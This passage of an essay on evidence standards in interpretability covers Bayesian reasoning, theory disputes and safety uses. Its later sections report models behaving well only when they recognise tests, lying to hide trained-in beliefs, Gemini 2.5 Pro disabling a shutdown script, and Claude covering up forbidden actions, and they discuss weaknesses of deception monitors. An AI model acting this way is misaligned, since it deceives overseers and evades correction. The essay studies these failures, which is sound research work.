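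Now suppose that every finding comes with a derivation good enough to raise the odds that it is real to even. If 450 of the 500 real findings and 300 of the 500 artefacts pass the same weak test, a finding that passes has a 60% probability of being real. If there is no derivation but only 5% of artefacts pass the test, 90 real findings and 45 artefacts pass, and the probability is 67%.

| | Before testing | After the weak test | After the strict test |
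|---|---|---|---|
| No derivation | 10% | 14% | 67% |
| Derivation that makes the odds even | 50% | 60% | 95% |

Many interpretability tests are closer to weak than strict. For example, random networks also achieve the scores used to judge autoencoder units. In such cases, making the test strict raises confidence slightly more than adding a theoretical derivation.

Pauker (2005), in *The Clinical Interpretation of Research*, gives a compact way to do such sums:

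odds after the test = odds before × (share of real findings that pass ÷ share of artefacts that pass)

Passing the weak test multiplies the odds that a finding is real by 1.5, and passing the strict one multiplies them by 18. The derivation multiplied them by 9, so it counted as much as passing a test that real findings pass nine times as often as artefacts, which is a lot of weight for a mathematical argument.

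Replication also raises the probability that a finding is true without any theory, as Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007) show in *Most Published Research Findings Are False*. Passing two independent strict tests would bring that probability to 97%. It would take seven independent weak tests to get past 60%, and repeats of a weak test are seldom independent, because an artefact that passes once will probably pass again.

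### Prior odds and bias

*Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Ioannidis, 2005) made this reasoning famous in medicine. Ioannidis estimated that a positive result from a good clinical trial is true about 85% of the time if the treatment had an even chance of working. For exploratory studies of possible causes of disease, where perhaps one candidate is real for every ten that are not, the figure is about 20%, even if the studies are large.

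Part of that gap comes from what Ioannidis calls bias, the share of analyses that should have come out negative but are reported as findings. Interpretability researchers have many opportunities to introduce it because they can choose among layers, prompts, metrics and ablation methods. If bias turns 30% of failures into passes, the probability after the strict test in the example falls from 67% to 24%.

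In a 2007 response also titled *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, Goodman and Greenland objected that the argument is partly circular, because the model allows no study to provide more than modest evidence. Ioannidis (2007) answered under the same title that his results range from 0.1% to 85%, and that the equations work for any strength of evidence. He also gave the highest probability that a perfect test can reach when bias remains, which is R/(R + u) for prior odds R and bias u. With 30% bias, the limit is 27% for odds of 1 to 9 and 77% for even odds. A stricter threshold therefore can't make up for a free choice of analysis, so researchers have to fix the analysis in advance or start from better odds.

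*Truth, Probability, and Frameworks* (Wren, 2005) raises a more basic objection, that nobody knows the prior probabilities. This is true of interpretability, where nobody has counted how many findings of each kind turn out to be real. But we can still calculate how high the prior must be for a finding that passes a test to be more likely real than not. In the unbiased example, it must be above 40% for the weak test, but only above about 5% for the strict test. A reader who can't choose between priors of 10% and 30% should therefore still doubt a finding that has passed only the weak test.

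### When a derivation deserves the increase

How much a derivation should raise confidence in a finding depends partly on how likely researchers would have been to find the same derivation if the finding were an artefact. The theorem about syntax trees holds for every tree, whether or not BERT contains any, so it should hardly change the odds that BERT does. A derivation should raise confidence more if it meets three conditions.

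A theory should raise confidence more when someone has checked its assumptions in the network. Suppose a theorem guarantees a structure if five assumptions hold, and each has an independent 85% chance of holding. The chance that all five hold is about 44%. If the structure would otherwise have a 10% chance of being there, the total is 0.44 + 0.56 × 0.10, or about 50%, even though each assumption is likely to hold. If a check shows that one of them clearly fails, the estimate returns to 10% unless experiments show that the result survives without that assumption.

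A theory should raise confidence in a finding more if it was not fitted to that finding. Suppose a wrong theory has a 5% chance of matching an observation. A theorist who already knows the observation and tries 20 independent wrong versions has a 64% chance of finding at least one that matches. If only the matching version is published, the match looks like stronger evidence than it is.

A theory should raise confidence more when it excludes outcomes that could have happened. The theory of syntax trees became harder to refute once it allowed links of any length. Even a definite prediction can be easy to satisfy. For example, one derivation predicted right angles between categories, but these also appeared with random vectors.

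### Prediction and accommodation

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether evidence supports a theory more strongly when the theory came first. A theory *predicts* a fact if it implies the fact before anyone observes it, and *accommodates* a fact that its author already knew. In the nineteenth century, William Whewell held that successful predictions deserve special weight. John Stuart Mill replied that they impress the uninformed but support a theory no more than already known facts do.

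Mendeleev's periodic table is the usual example for the view that predicting a result supports a theory more than fitting a known one. The table arranged about sixty known elements, but chemists are often said to have been more impressed by the discovery of gallium and scandium, which it had predicted. Peter Lipton later defended such a preference on the grounds that someone who already knows the answer can bend a theory to fit it, perhaps without noticing.

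On the other hand, whether a theory implies a fact is a matter of logic and doesn't depend on when someone observed the fact. Einstein derived the extra shift in Mercury's orbit from general relativity more than half a century after astronomers found that the orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory allows. He had no adjustable number to produce the extra shift, and physicists rightly took the result as strong evidence for his theory. John Worrall and others therefore argue that what matters is whether the theorist used the fact to build the theory.

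Readers of a paper rarely know how many versions of a theory its authors discarded. A new prediction is valuable because it shows, even without that knowledge, that the authors didn't fit the theory to the result. A derivation of a known result can be equally good evidence, but readers have to check how many choices went into it.

Most derivations in interpretability are fitted to findings that were already known. The forum post *On Developing a Mathematical Theory of Interpretability* observes that mathematics in the field can seem mainly reactive, adding rigour afterwards or building narrow models of things people have already seen. This is hard to avoid because proofs take much longer than informal observations. The post expresses the hope that the mathematics will eventually yield predictions of its own, as it did in physics. The symmetry theory of word statistics is an early example,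 since it predicted curves and error rates as well as the known circles.

### The case for more theory

Psychology has many findings and little general theory, and by some counts half of its published results don't replicate. Most psychologists blame poor statistics and selective reporting, but some also blame the lack of theory. In 2011, physicists measured neutrinos that seemed to travel faster than light. They suspected a fault because relativity ruled the result out, and they found a badly connected cable. But no general theory in psychology predicts or rules out the reported finding that students walk more slowly after a reminder of old age. Psychologists therefore can't tell whether to be surprised by it or whether to expect it in other countries, and repeating every experiment everywhere to find out would cost too much.

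A theory can also make more precise predictions than intuition. We know intuitively that people tend to copy majorities, but mathematical models of how social learning evolved imply that, under certain conditions, they do so disproportionately. If 60% of colleagues use a program, for example, a newcomer would adopt it with a probability above 60%. Experiments have found this pattern. But there is little evidence that theory improves replication. Behavioural economics has more formal theory than psychology, yet its findings replicate only slightly better, and its stricter statistical practices may explain the difference.

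Simon and colleagues want something similar for neural networks. They propose a *learning mechanics*, a mathematical theory of training that would predict measurable quantities, such as a network's performance and the statistics of its activations. They compare it to physics and interpretability to biology. It could help interpretability by turning four working assumptions into precise statements:

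- **Linearity:** features correspond to directions in activation space.
- **Locality:** a feature or circuit sits in a particular part of the network.
- **Sparsity:** each feature or circuit matters for only a small share of inputs.
- **Compositionality:** complicated computations are built from simpler, reusable ones.

A theory could derive each assumption from the data and the training process, and show where the assumption fails. That would change how confident we should be in many findings at once. For example, if a theory showed that linearity fails in some kind of network, we should start with less confidence in every search for single directions there, however good any individual result looked.

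Simon and colleagues also explain why this won't be enough. Meaningful categories are hard to express in mathematics. For example, nobody can write a formula that tells cats from dogs by their pixels. They expect learning mechanics to be too low-level to answer questions about meaning without help from interpretability. It is also meant more to predict average behaviour accurately than to guarantee worst-case behaviour. They answer the objection that decades of work have produced no theory of deep learning by arguing that the systems worth explaining are recent and that major sciences have usually taken several decades to develop.

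### Mechanisms and trials in medicine

The debate over how far to act on results that nobody can explain is older in medicine. In 2007, the philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson proposed that establishing a cause in medicine normally takes two kinds of evidence. One is evidence that the cause makes a difference to the outcome, as in a trial where more treated patients recover. The other is evidence of a mechanism that connects them. They argued that without a mechanism, the difference might be due to chance, a flaw in the study or some other factor.

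Critics answer that doctors have often been right to act without a mechanism. In 1847, Ignaz Semmelweis had doctors at a maternity clinic in Vienna wash their hands in a chlorine solution, and deaths from childbed fever fell sharply. Germ theory didn't yet exist to explain why, and many physicians rejected the practice. Treatments based on plausible mechanisms have also done harm. Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are associated with sudden death, so doctors prescribed drugs that suppress them. When a large trial in the late 1980s compared two of these drugs with a placebo, patients who took the drugs were more than twice as likely to die.

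Defenders of the thesis reply that it requires only evidence that a mechanism exists, not a full account of it, and that Semmelweis had some evidence of this kind. This makes the thesis easier to defend but less demanding. If a well-run trial can itself provide evidence of a mechanism by ruling out other explanations, the thesis no longer rules out relying on trials alone. Jeremy Howick, a philosopher of medicine, argues that good comparative studies can be enough, and that reasoning from mechanisms deserves weight only when the mechanism is well understood and complete.

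In interpretability, a derivation is like a drug's mechanism, and controlled interventions on several newly trained networks are like its trial. Ayonrinde and Jaburi draw a related distinction between believing a model's answer because of its track record and believing it because of how the model reached it. They want interpretability to provide the second kind of reason. A track record is a good guide only while conditions stay the same, just as a drug trial in adults doesn't show what the drug does in children. A mechanism is most useful for such extrapolations, and a derivation is likewise most useful when a network differs from those researchers have tested.

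### The information bottleneck

A theory can also lend credibility to a result that depends on how researchers measure it. Naftali Tishby and colleagues developed the *information bottleneck* account of deep learning, in which each layer of a network should keep what helps to predict the answer and discard the rest of the input. In 2017, Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported seeing this happen. They trained a small network on 4,096 input patterns and estimated the *mutual information* between each layer and the input, which is how many bits the layer's activations reveal about the input. This information rose as the network fitted the data, then fell. They proposed that this compression explains why networks generalise, and that it comes from the randomness of training on small batches of examples.

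Saxe, Bansal and colleagues dispute all three claims in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (2019), an updated version of a 2018 conference paper. The network used the activation function tanh, which squashes every number into the range from −1 to 1. When they replaced tanh with ReLU, the compression disappeared from the hidden layers.

The way information was measured explains this. In a network without noise, mutual information is generally infinite if activations can take any value, so Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby sorted them into 30 bins of equal width. For example, one neuron might receive four equally likely inputs, −2, −1, 1 and 2. With a weight of 0.5, tanh gives −0.76, −0.46, 0.46 and 0.76. These fall into four bins, which carry two bits of information. With a weight of 5, all four outputs lie within 0.0001 of −1 or 1, so they fall into two bins and carry one bit. Training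 tends to increase the weights, so the measured information falls. But the four outputs are still different numbers, and the network doesn't use the bins.

The other two claims also failed in these experiments. Some networks generalised well without compressing, while tanh networks trained on 30% of the data compressed and still overfitted. Training on all the examples at once, which removes the randomness from the training steps, produced about as much compression. The proposed derivation also had a gap. It started from the premise that random training steps maximise uncertainty about the weights, and concluded that a layer keeps as little information as possible about its input. But uncertainty about which weights training will produce doesn't imply uncertainty about the inputs once those weights are fixed.

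During the paper's public review, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby replied that Saxe and colleagues didn't know how to estimate mutual information, and offered a ReLU network that did show both phases. Saxe and colleagues tried two more estimators and still found no compression in ReLU layers. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell, 2019) partly supported the original account. It used bins that adapt to the activations and found compression without saturating functions like tanh. However, the compression varied greatly between random starts, and only compression in the last layer correlated with better generalisation.

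Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021), in *Information Bottleneck*, trained networks whose activations could take only a limited number of values, so they could calculate the information exactly instead of estimating it. The output layer compressed in every experiment. Among the hidden layers, only the last compressed in tanh networks, and none did in ReLU networks. The original observation was therefore not just an artefact of binning, but compression is not a general phase of training.

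The broader idea that networks learn by compressing their input could still be right. Saxe and colleagues found that when 70 of 100 inputs were pure noise, a network lost information about those inputs, even though its total information about the input rose. They say the principle may help in designing networks with built-in noise, and Simon and colleagues still expect some version of the compression idea to hold. The mistake was to treat a measured curve as confirmation of the theory before checking whether the curve depended on the activation function and the bins.

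### Neural collapse

Researchers observed neural collapse before they had a theorem for it. In neural collapse, a classifier's last-layer activations gather at one point per class, and these points are equally spaced. For *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) trained 480 networks, covering three architectures and seven image datasets, and continued long after the networks had classified almost every training image correctly. The spread within each class shrank towards zero. The class means, measured from their common centre, approached equal lengths and equal angles, with a cosine of −1/(C − 1) between any two for C classes, which is an angle of 96.4° for ten classes.

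The angles alone would be weak evidence, because random vectors in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, and subtracting the average from ten perpendicular vectors of equal length leaves exactly these angles. But the networks moved towards the pattern during training, and random vectors wouldn't explain why images of the same class ended up at almost the same point.

Derivations followed within months. *Neural collapse with unconstrained features* (2020) ignores the earlier layers and treats the last layer's activations as numbers that training can set freely. Many later versions add a penalty on long activations, which makes the collapse easy to understand. For fixed output weights, the usual loss functions are bowl-shaped, so replacing two different activations of the same class with their average can't increase the total loss, and it reduces the penalty. For example, the squares of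 1 and 3 add up to 10, while the squares of 2 and 2 add up to only 8. So in the best solution, all activations of a class are the same.

The equal angles are the widest possible. If C vectors have length one and an average cosine of c between pairs, the squared length of their sum is C + C(C − 1)c. A squared length can't be negative, so c can't be lower than −1/(C − 1).

Critics objected that real activations aren't free, since they depend on the images and on every earlier layer. Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2025) answer part of this objection in *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers*. They prove that the best solutions for ResNets and transformers with a penalty on large weights are approximately collapsed, and get closer to full collapse as the networks get deeper. Their experiments on image data show more collapse in deeper networks, as the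 theory predicts. The proof assumes classes of equal size and, like other optimality results, doesn't show whether training finds these solutions.

After results from 480 networks, theory could add little confidence that the pattern was real. It was more useful for showing what the pattern depends on. Papyan and colleagues had also credited neural collapse with better generalisation, but the first derivation gave a reason to be cautious about that claim, because its freely chosen activations exist only for the training images. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, confirmed collapse on training images in most of their experiments, though with one architecture some spread remained on two of the datasets. On new images, the activations did not collapse. In several experiments, last-layer activations were less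 useful for other tasks in networks that had collapsed further on their training data.

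## What a safety claim needs from a finding

How much confidence a finding needs depends on what people do with it. A wrong lead in an investigation wastes some time, while a wrong guarantee could put a dangerous model into use. Safety work draws on interpretability for claims of three strengths:

| Use | Example | Evidence needed | What a derivation would add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicion | "This model may know it is being tested" | A lead that other methods can check | Very little |
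| Monitoring | "This probe catches 70% of lies and flags 1% of honest replies" | Error rates measured on the kind of case the monitor will face | A reason to expect similar error rates in new situations |
| Guarantee | "This model will not do that on any input of this kind" | An argument that covers inputs nobody has tried | A reason that extends to networks nobody has trained yet |

### Raising a suspicion

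*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Nanda, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, describes a case from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing alignment tests because it had become much better at recognising tests and behaving well in them. When Jack Lindsey's team subtracted a steering vector for awareness of being tested, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The team had made the vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts and had only a rough idea of what was happening inside the model.

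The experiment was a good enough reason to distrust the original 0%, but the 8% is not a reliable estimate of how the model would behave in real use. Steering can have side effects, and several other vectors also stopped the model from mentioning tests but did not bring out the bad behaviour.

A lead can even come from a tool that isn't explicitly trained to be truthful. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and another copy to rebuild the activation from the description. The training rewards accurate rebuilding but doesn't explicitly reward true descriptions. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions suggested that the model sometimes believed it was being tested without saying so. The researchers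 then confirmed this with independent methods, so the conclusion doesn't rest on the descriptions alone.

A negative result is harder to interpret. It means little unless someone has measured how often the tool finds problems that exist, usually by planting some. Anthropic trained a model with a hidden objective and gave it to four teams of auditors who did not know what the objective was. Sparse autoencoders were among the tools that helped uncover it. If a tool finds nine out of ten planted objectives, a negative result is mildly reassuring, at least about objectives like the planted ones.

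### Monitoring for deception

A monitor runs without a researcher checking each result, so its users need to know its error rates. In the best-known attempt to monitor for deception, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) fitted linear probes to activations from pairs of prompts, one honest and one deceptive. They reported that the probes caught at least 96% of deceptive replies while flagging 1% of honest ones. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, repeated the work and found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold for flagging a reply. After they corrected it, the share of deceptive replies caught fell to 73.2%.

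If lies are rare, most of a monitor's alarms would be false even at the original figure. Suppose it scans 100,000 replies, of which 100 are lies. At 73.2%, it catches 73 of them and also flags 999 honest replies, so about 7% of its alarms are correct. At 96%, about 9% would be. That may be acceptable if an alarm triggers an easy second check, but not if it shuts down the model.

Papers often summarise a probe by its *AUROC*, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen deceptive example higher than a randomly chosen honest one. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so it can be high even when the probe performs poorly at the threshold a monitor would use. *AgentDecept* (2026) tests probes on AI agents that use tools under pressure. Its probe for falsified information had an AUROC of 0.979. The probe caught 56.8% of the runs that contained falsification at a threshold that flagged 2% of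 neutral turns, but only 18.9% at a threshold that flagged 1%.

Those false alarms are counted per turn, while the successes are counted per run. If honest runs have 20 turns each and the alarms are independent, a 2% rate per turn would set off at least one alarm in about a third of them. The probe also read GLM-4.7-Flash's activations as that model processed transcripts written by Gemini. The probe may therefore detect signs of falsification in the text, but it can't show what Gemini represented internally while writing that text.

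### Lies that models were trained to tell

The situations that matter most are new ones, especially those in which a capable model has acquired a hidden aim in training and lies to conceal it. Nobody has a collection of real examples, so researchers train models to stand in for them. Cooney and colleagues point out that many of these models may not be lying. They define a lie as a false statement that the model believes is false. A model trained to call the sky green is lying only if it still believes the sky is blue. It might instead have come to believe the sky is green, or have learned the reply as a reflex. They surveyed seven families of such models and found little evidence that the models believed their false statements were false.

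They therefore trained 13 models whose beliefs show up in their written reasoning. One believes that every user is female. When asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it reasons that the user is a woman and chooses the feminine "allée", but it denies knowing the user's gender when asked directly.

Cooney and colleagues compared four detectors on these models and on models that had only been told to lie. The first was a probe like that of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. The second was a probe trained on conversations that continue with a question such as "Did you lie?" The third used the probabilities of the model's answers to follow-up questions, and the fourth was a language model that read the written reasoning. They scored each detector by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies passed. Guessing scores 0.5.

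All four detectors were better at detecting lies told under instruction when the model was more capable, across 31 models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters. The two earlier methods and the "Did you lie?" probe had median scores of 0.81 to 0.85 on the models on which the 13 were based. On the 13, the two earlier methods fell to about 0.5 and the probe to 0.65. The detector that reads written reasoning scored 0.82, but it had an advantage because the researchers had selected models whose beliefs could be read in that reasoning.

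This advantage is hard to avoid. To show that a model is lying, researchers have to show what it believes, which is a kind of lie detection. So every test set built this way contains only lies that some method can already detect.

Cooney and colleagues distinguish two hopes for lie detectors. The weak hope is that they will be one useful auditing tool among several. The strong hope is that they will support confident claims about what a model believes, such as being 95% sure that a model doesn't believe it has a certain goal. Cooney and colleagues consider the weak hope plausible and the strong one well out of reach.

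Specialised probes may help detect known kinds of deception. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, found that a single universal probe improved AUROC by 0.032, compared with 0.108 for choosing the best probe for each type of deception. The larger figure is optimistic because they chose the probes after seeing the results, although tests on synthetic data suggested that someone who knew the type in advance could achieve that improvement. The choice of training prompts accounted for 70.6% of the variation in probe performance.

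Testing across types takes data that often don't exist. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) fits probes to four open models and tests the probes on up to three kinds of lie they weren't trained on. Data were available on all three kinds for the Llama model, two for Mistral and Qwen, and one for Gemma.

If a theory showed that training makes a model represent all its lies along one direction, a probe fitted to lies the model was instructed to tell should also work on lies it learned to tell in training. The theory's conditions would show when to expect the probe to fail. No one has derived such a result for deception, so a measured error rate applies only to lies like those in the test. The number of test cases also limits the claim. A monitor that flags none of 100 honest replies may still have a false-alarm rate of up to about 3%, at 95% confidence.

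### Sparse autoencoders against simple probes

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team published a test of classifiers for harmful intent in users' prompts. On data unlike the training examples, classifiers based on sparse autoencoder units did worse than ordinary linear probes, which also need less compute. Researchers had hoped that autoencoders would make better monitors, because if a unit responds to harmful intent itself, a classifier built on it should be less likely to pick up accidental features of its training examples. Partly because of the test result, the team gave fundamental research on autoencoders a lower priority.

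Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, reached a similar conclusion for several other tasks. Autoencoders at first seemed good at spotting accidental correlations and poor-quality datasets, but simple methods did about as well. The researchers write in *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* that early gains repeatedly disappeared once they worked hard on the comparison method.

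One likely reason is that a linear probe can use whatever the autoencoder leaves out of its reconstruction. Autoencoders are still useful because, unlike probes, they don't need labelled examples of what to find. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends autoencoders for discovering things nobody thought to look for, and a purpose-made dataset when the target is already known. Autoencoders are therefore better suited to suggesting possible problems than to monitoring.

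### Proofs about a single network

Testing alone can't establish that a rare behaviour never occurs. If 10,000 randomly chosen tests turn up no failure, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 3,300. Lowering that limit to 1 in a million takes about three million tests without a failure, and the inputs in use must resemble those in the tests.

A mathematical proof about a network can cover inputs that nobody has tested. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied small transformers trained to output the largest of K numbers. They used explanations of how the networks work to shorten proofs that each network's accuracy is at least a certain value.

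Suppose K is 4 and the numbers run from 0 to 63. The simplest proof is to run the network on all 64⁴ inputs, about 16.8 million. This gives the exact accuracy, but each extra number in the input makes the proof 64 times as long.

Now suppose someone discovers that the network attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. In an idealised version, each number gets r times as much attention as the number just below it, and a candidate's score is the total attention on its copies. The hardest input with 5 as the answer is 5, 4, 4, 4, because the attention on the three 4s is added together. If r is 4, the 5 gets 4/7 of the attention and the 4s get 3/7, so the network answers correctly. If r is 2, the 5 gets 2/5 and the 4s get 3/5, so it answers incorrectly.

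In general, the network is right on every input if the ratio r is above 3. Someone who knows this can replace 16.8 million runs with a few thousand checks, by checking r for the 63 pairs of neighbouring numbers and a table of 64 × 64 entries to make sure that copying works.

Trained weights only roughly follow such an explanation, so the proof also has to bound how much the unexplained parts could lower accuracy. A short proof assumes the worst about each of these parts, so the accuracy it guarantees is lower than the true accuracy. A longer proof can examine more cases and guarantee a figure closer to the true one. The extremes are running the model on every input, which gives the exact accuracy, and an empty proof, which guarantees 0%.

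Gross and colleagues call the main obstacle compounding structureless errors. Suppose 100 leftover terms, with no known pattern, each change a score by up to 0.1 in either direction. If their signs are random, they will typically add up to no more than about 1, but a proof that assumes the worst case for every term must allow for a total of 10. If the right answer leads by 3, the proof will fail even though the network will almost always be right.

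The method's advantage over most tests of explanations is that a false explanation can't produce a false guarantee. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes a program that receives the network's weights and the proposed explanation and returns a bound that holds in the worst case. If the explanation is false, the bound still holds, but it is weak or takes a lot of compute. Researchers can therefore use the bound to grade explanations, as Wu, Jaburi and colleagues did with such proofs in the dispute over group multiplication.

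The networks in the 2024 paper had one layer of attention and no MLPs. Gross and colleagues couldn't greatly shorten the part of the proof about copying, and they learned nothing fundamentally new about the networks from the proofs. The task also has a right answer for every input, so accuracy is easy to define, but nobody has a comparable definition of deception that a proof could use.

Such a proof certifies one set of weights on a stated range of inputs. It doesn't explain why training produced those weights, and someone has to rerun the checks after retraining. By contrast, the derived theorems about modular addition cover whole classes of networks, but they can't certify a particular network until someone has checked that it meets their assumptions. Derivations would matter most for claims about models that don't exist yet, such as that a training method never produces a certain behaviour.

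### Whether striking patterns have reasons

Proofs may be too much to expect for large networks. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, is looking for explanations that are less strict than proofs but still rest on a network's structure. Its work draws on the mathematician Timothy Gowers's idea that when an apparently outrageous coincidence occurs in mathematics, there is a reason for it.

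A pattern can have a convincing explanation before it has a proof. The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* gives an example from prime numbers. Primes that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 are, in a certain sense, more common than those that leave 1. Below 100, there are 13 of the first kind and 11 of the second. Mathematicians understood informally why, but when ARC wrote the paper, the only proof assumed strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis.

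ARC turned the idea into a precise conjecture about reversible circuits, which scramble strings of 3n bits so that every output comes from exactly one input. Such a circuit would have a striking property if no input ending in n zeros gave an output ending in n zeros. With n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and a random scrambling would send about 1,024 of them to outputs that also end in ten zeros. The chance that it would send none there is about 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵.

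The conjecture is that there is a fast program that checks circuits with the help of advice. For every circuit with the striking property, some reasonably short piece of advice makes the program accept the circuit, but for 99% of random circuits, no advice does. The advice serves as an explanation. *Amplifying the computational no coincidence conjecture* describes the conjecture as something ARC's approach to explaining neural networks might need, and shows that a further assumption would make the conjecture much stronger.

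One objection is that some unlikely statements are bound to be true for no reason, and nobody can say in general which ones deserve an explanation. Hilton, of ARC, answers by counting how many to expect. Ten bits can specify about 1,000 statements. If each has a 1% chance of being true, about ten will be, and those need no explanation. The principle applies only when coincidences are much more common than this. Hilton also says that if random circuits often had the striking property, it would no longer be an outrageous coincidence, and ARC would have to give up the conjecture.

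A more serious limit for safety is that, even if the conjecture is true, the program may accept some circuits that lack the property, as long as it accepts few random ones. Acceptance therefore shows that a circuit is unusual, but doesn't show that it never produces the forbidden output. The conjecture also implies only that advice exists, and finding it could be hopelessly slow.

A striking finding isn't important just because a true principle explains it. For example, there is a reason why categories in language models are at right angles to each other, but it applies almost equally to random vectors.

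To extend the idea to neural networks, we need to know how a network without structure behaves. *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar and Aaronson, 2025) proves that very wide networks with random weights have nearly independent outputs exactly when the activation function averages zero on normally distributed inputs. Tanh meets this condition, but ReLU averages about 0.40 and has to be shifted down by that amount to meet it.

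ARC's later work centres on the matching sampling principle. *Low probability estimation* describes it as the idea that anything one can estimate by running a network on random inputs should be possible to estimate at least as well from the network's structure. This could help greatly with rare failures, which random tests hardly ever hit. Methods that look inside the network have already beaten simple sampling on such cases. But the theoretical work so far concerns simple networks with random weights. In *Returning to ARC*, ARC's executive director calls the plan to detect misalignment through mechanistic explanations an ambitious bet.

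### How much understanding to aim for

Researchers disagree about whether to pursue the understanding that a guarantee would need. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that DeepMind's team had turned away from complete reverse-engineering. The team was disappointed by the progress so far, including its own, and found that most existing techniques struggle with large models that reason at length and act as agents. Those models also now show behaviour worth studying directly, such as deception and awareness of being tested.

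The team recommends measuring progress on *proxy tasks*, tasks on today's models that stand in for a goal about future ones, and trying the simplest method first. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. The researchers could tell from its written reasoning, without examining its activations, that it was confused about which instruction took priority. Once the prompt stated that shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

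The weak point of this approach is that a proxy can stop tracking the real goal. *Balancing rigor and utility*, a review of the post, objects that the post offers no procedure for noticing when this happens. The DeepMind team does warn about the problem and recommends regularly trying to break one's own proxies. Lie detection shows how easily a proxy can fail. Instructed lies were the standard proxy for lies acquired in training, but probes that did well on instructed lies did badly on those acquired in training.

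In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao of OpenAI defends the older aim of full understanding. Gao compares current methods to finding a bug by printing a few values at a time, and full understanding to using a debugger, which reveals many wrong assumptions at once. Someone who knows why a safety method works can better judge whether it will work on future models, just as someone who can derive a result can better judge whether it will hold when conditions change.

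As evidence of progress, Gao cites circuits of about half a dozen attention channels and neurons for behaviours roughly as complex as choosing the indirect object. GPT-2's circuit for that task has 26 heads with 64 channels each, or 1,664 channels. But Gao's team trained the models with the smaller circuits to be sparse, so the comparison doesn't show that ordinary models can be simplified as much. Gao also acknowledges that existing methods score zero on the strictest tests of understanding.

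A commenter on the post doubts that the goal is attainable, because answering a question about a model with certainty requires ruling out hidden structure anywhere in it that would change the answer, and a large model has too much detail for a person to do this. If the aim is only to be more reliable than simpler methods, the commenter sees little reason to call it ambitious. Backup heads like those in GPT-2 make even this weaker aim harder to achieve in practice.

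Some recent work is more optimistic about studying neurons directly. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that researchers blamed superposition for confusing neurons when the causes were more ordinary. In InceptionV1, an early image model, almost none of the last layer's neurons made sense. With later improvements to the architecture and no change in size or data, at least 99% of them did. If this holds for language models, researchers could study neurons without training autoencoders first. They would still need to run the usual tests of whether the network uses a readable neuron. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, report that single neurons detect harmful text better than keyword searches but usually less well than trained classifiers. They also report that steering models with single neurons works about as well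 as using trained methods.

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott say they think mechanistic interpretability is likely to fail. They compare AI models to the weather, which meteorologists don't predict by tracking individual molecules. A large model's weights take up terabytes, so any explanation short enough to grasp must leave out most of the detail, including unusual cases, where many of the dangers lie. They add that saliency maps, studies of single neurons and sparse autoencoders each looked promising until later tests gave disappointing results.

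The argument about unusual cases is a strong objection to guarantees. It resembles the obstacle that Gross and colleagues met, where weights without a simple pattern spoiled the proofs. It is a weaker objection to using findings to raise suspicion or monitor models, since neither requires a complete explanation. The judgement that returns have been close to nonexistent also predates the audits of Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Hendrycks and Hiscott themselves favour looking inside models by working with patterns across many neurons, which is how steering vectors and linear probes work.

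Anthropic's interpretability team, long the best-known advocate of full understanding, has also moved towards shorter-term goals. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to focus mainly on breaking networks down into interpretable parts and describing how these interact. It now gives more weight to work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, especially monitoring for misalignment that a model doesn't put into words and tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour. The team still does basic research on how models think and generalise.

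Claude and other systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what the models were thinking at the time. Alignment training also often generalises poorly, so the team wants to predict its effects. Written reasoning may be becoming less informative, too. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

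The results on lie detection make the last reason especially pressing. The only detector that did well on models trained to lie was the one that read their written reasoning. If models write down less of their reasoning, monitors will have to rely more on activations, and detectors that use activations have so far done little better than chance on such lies.
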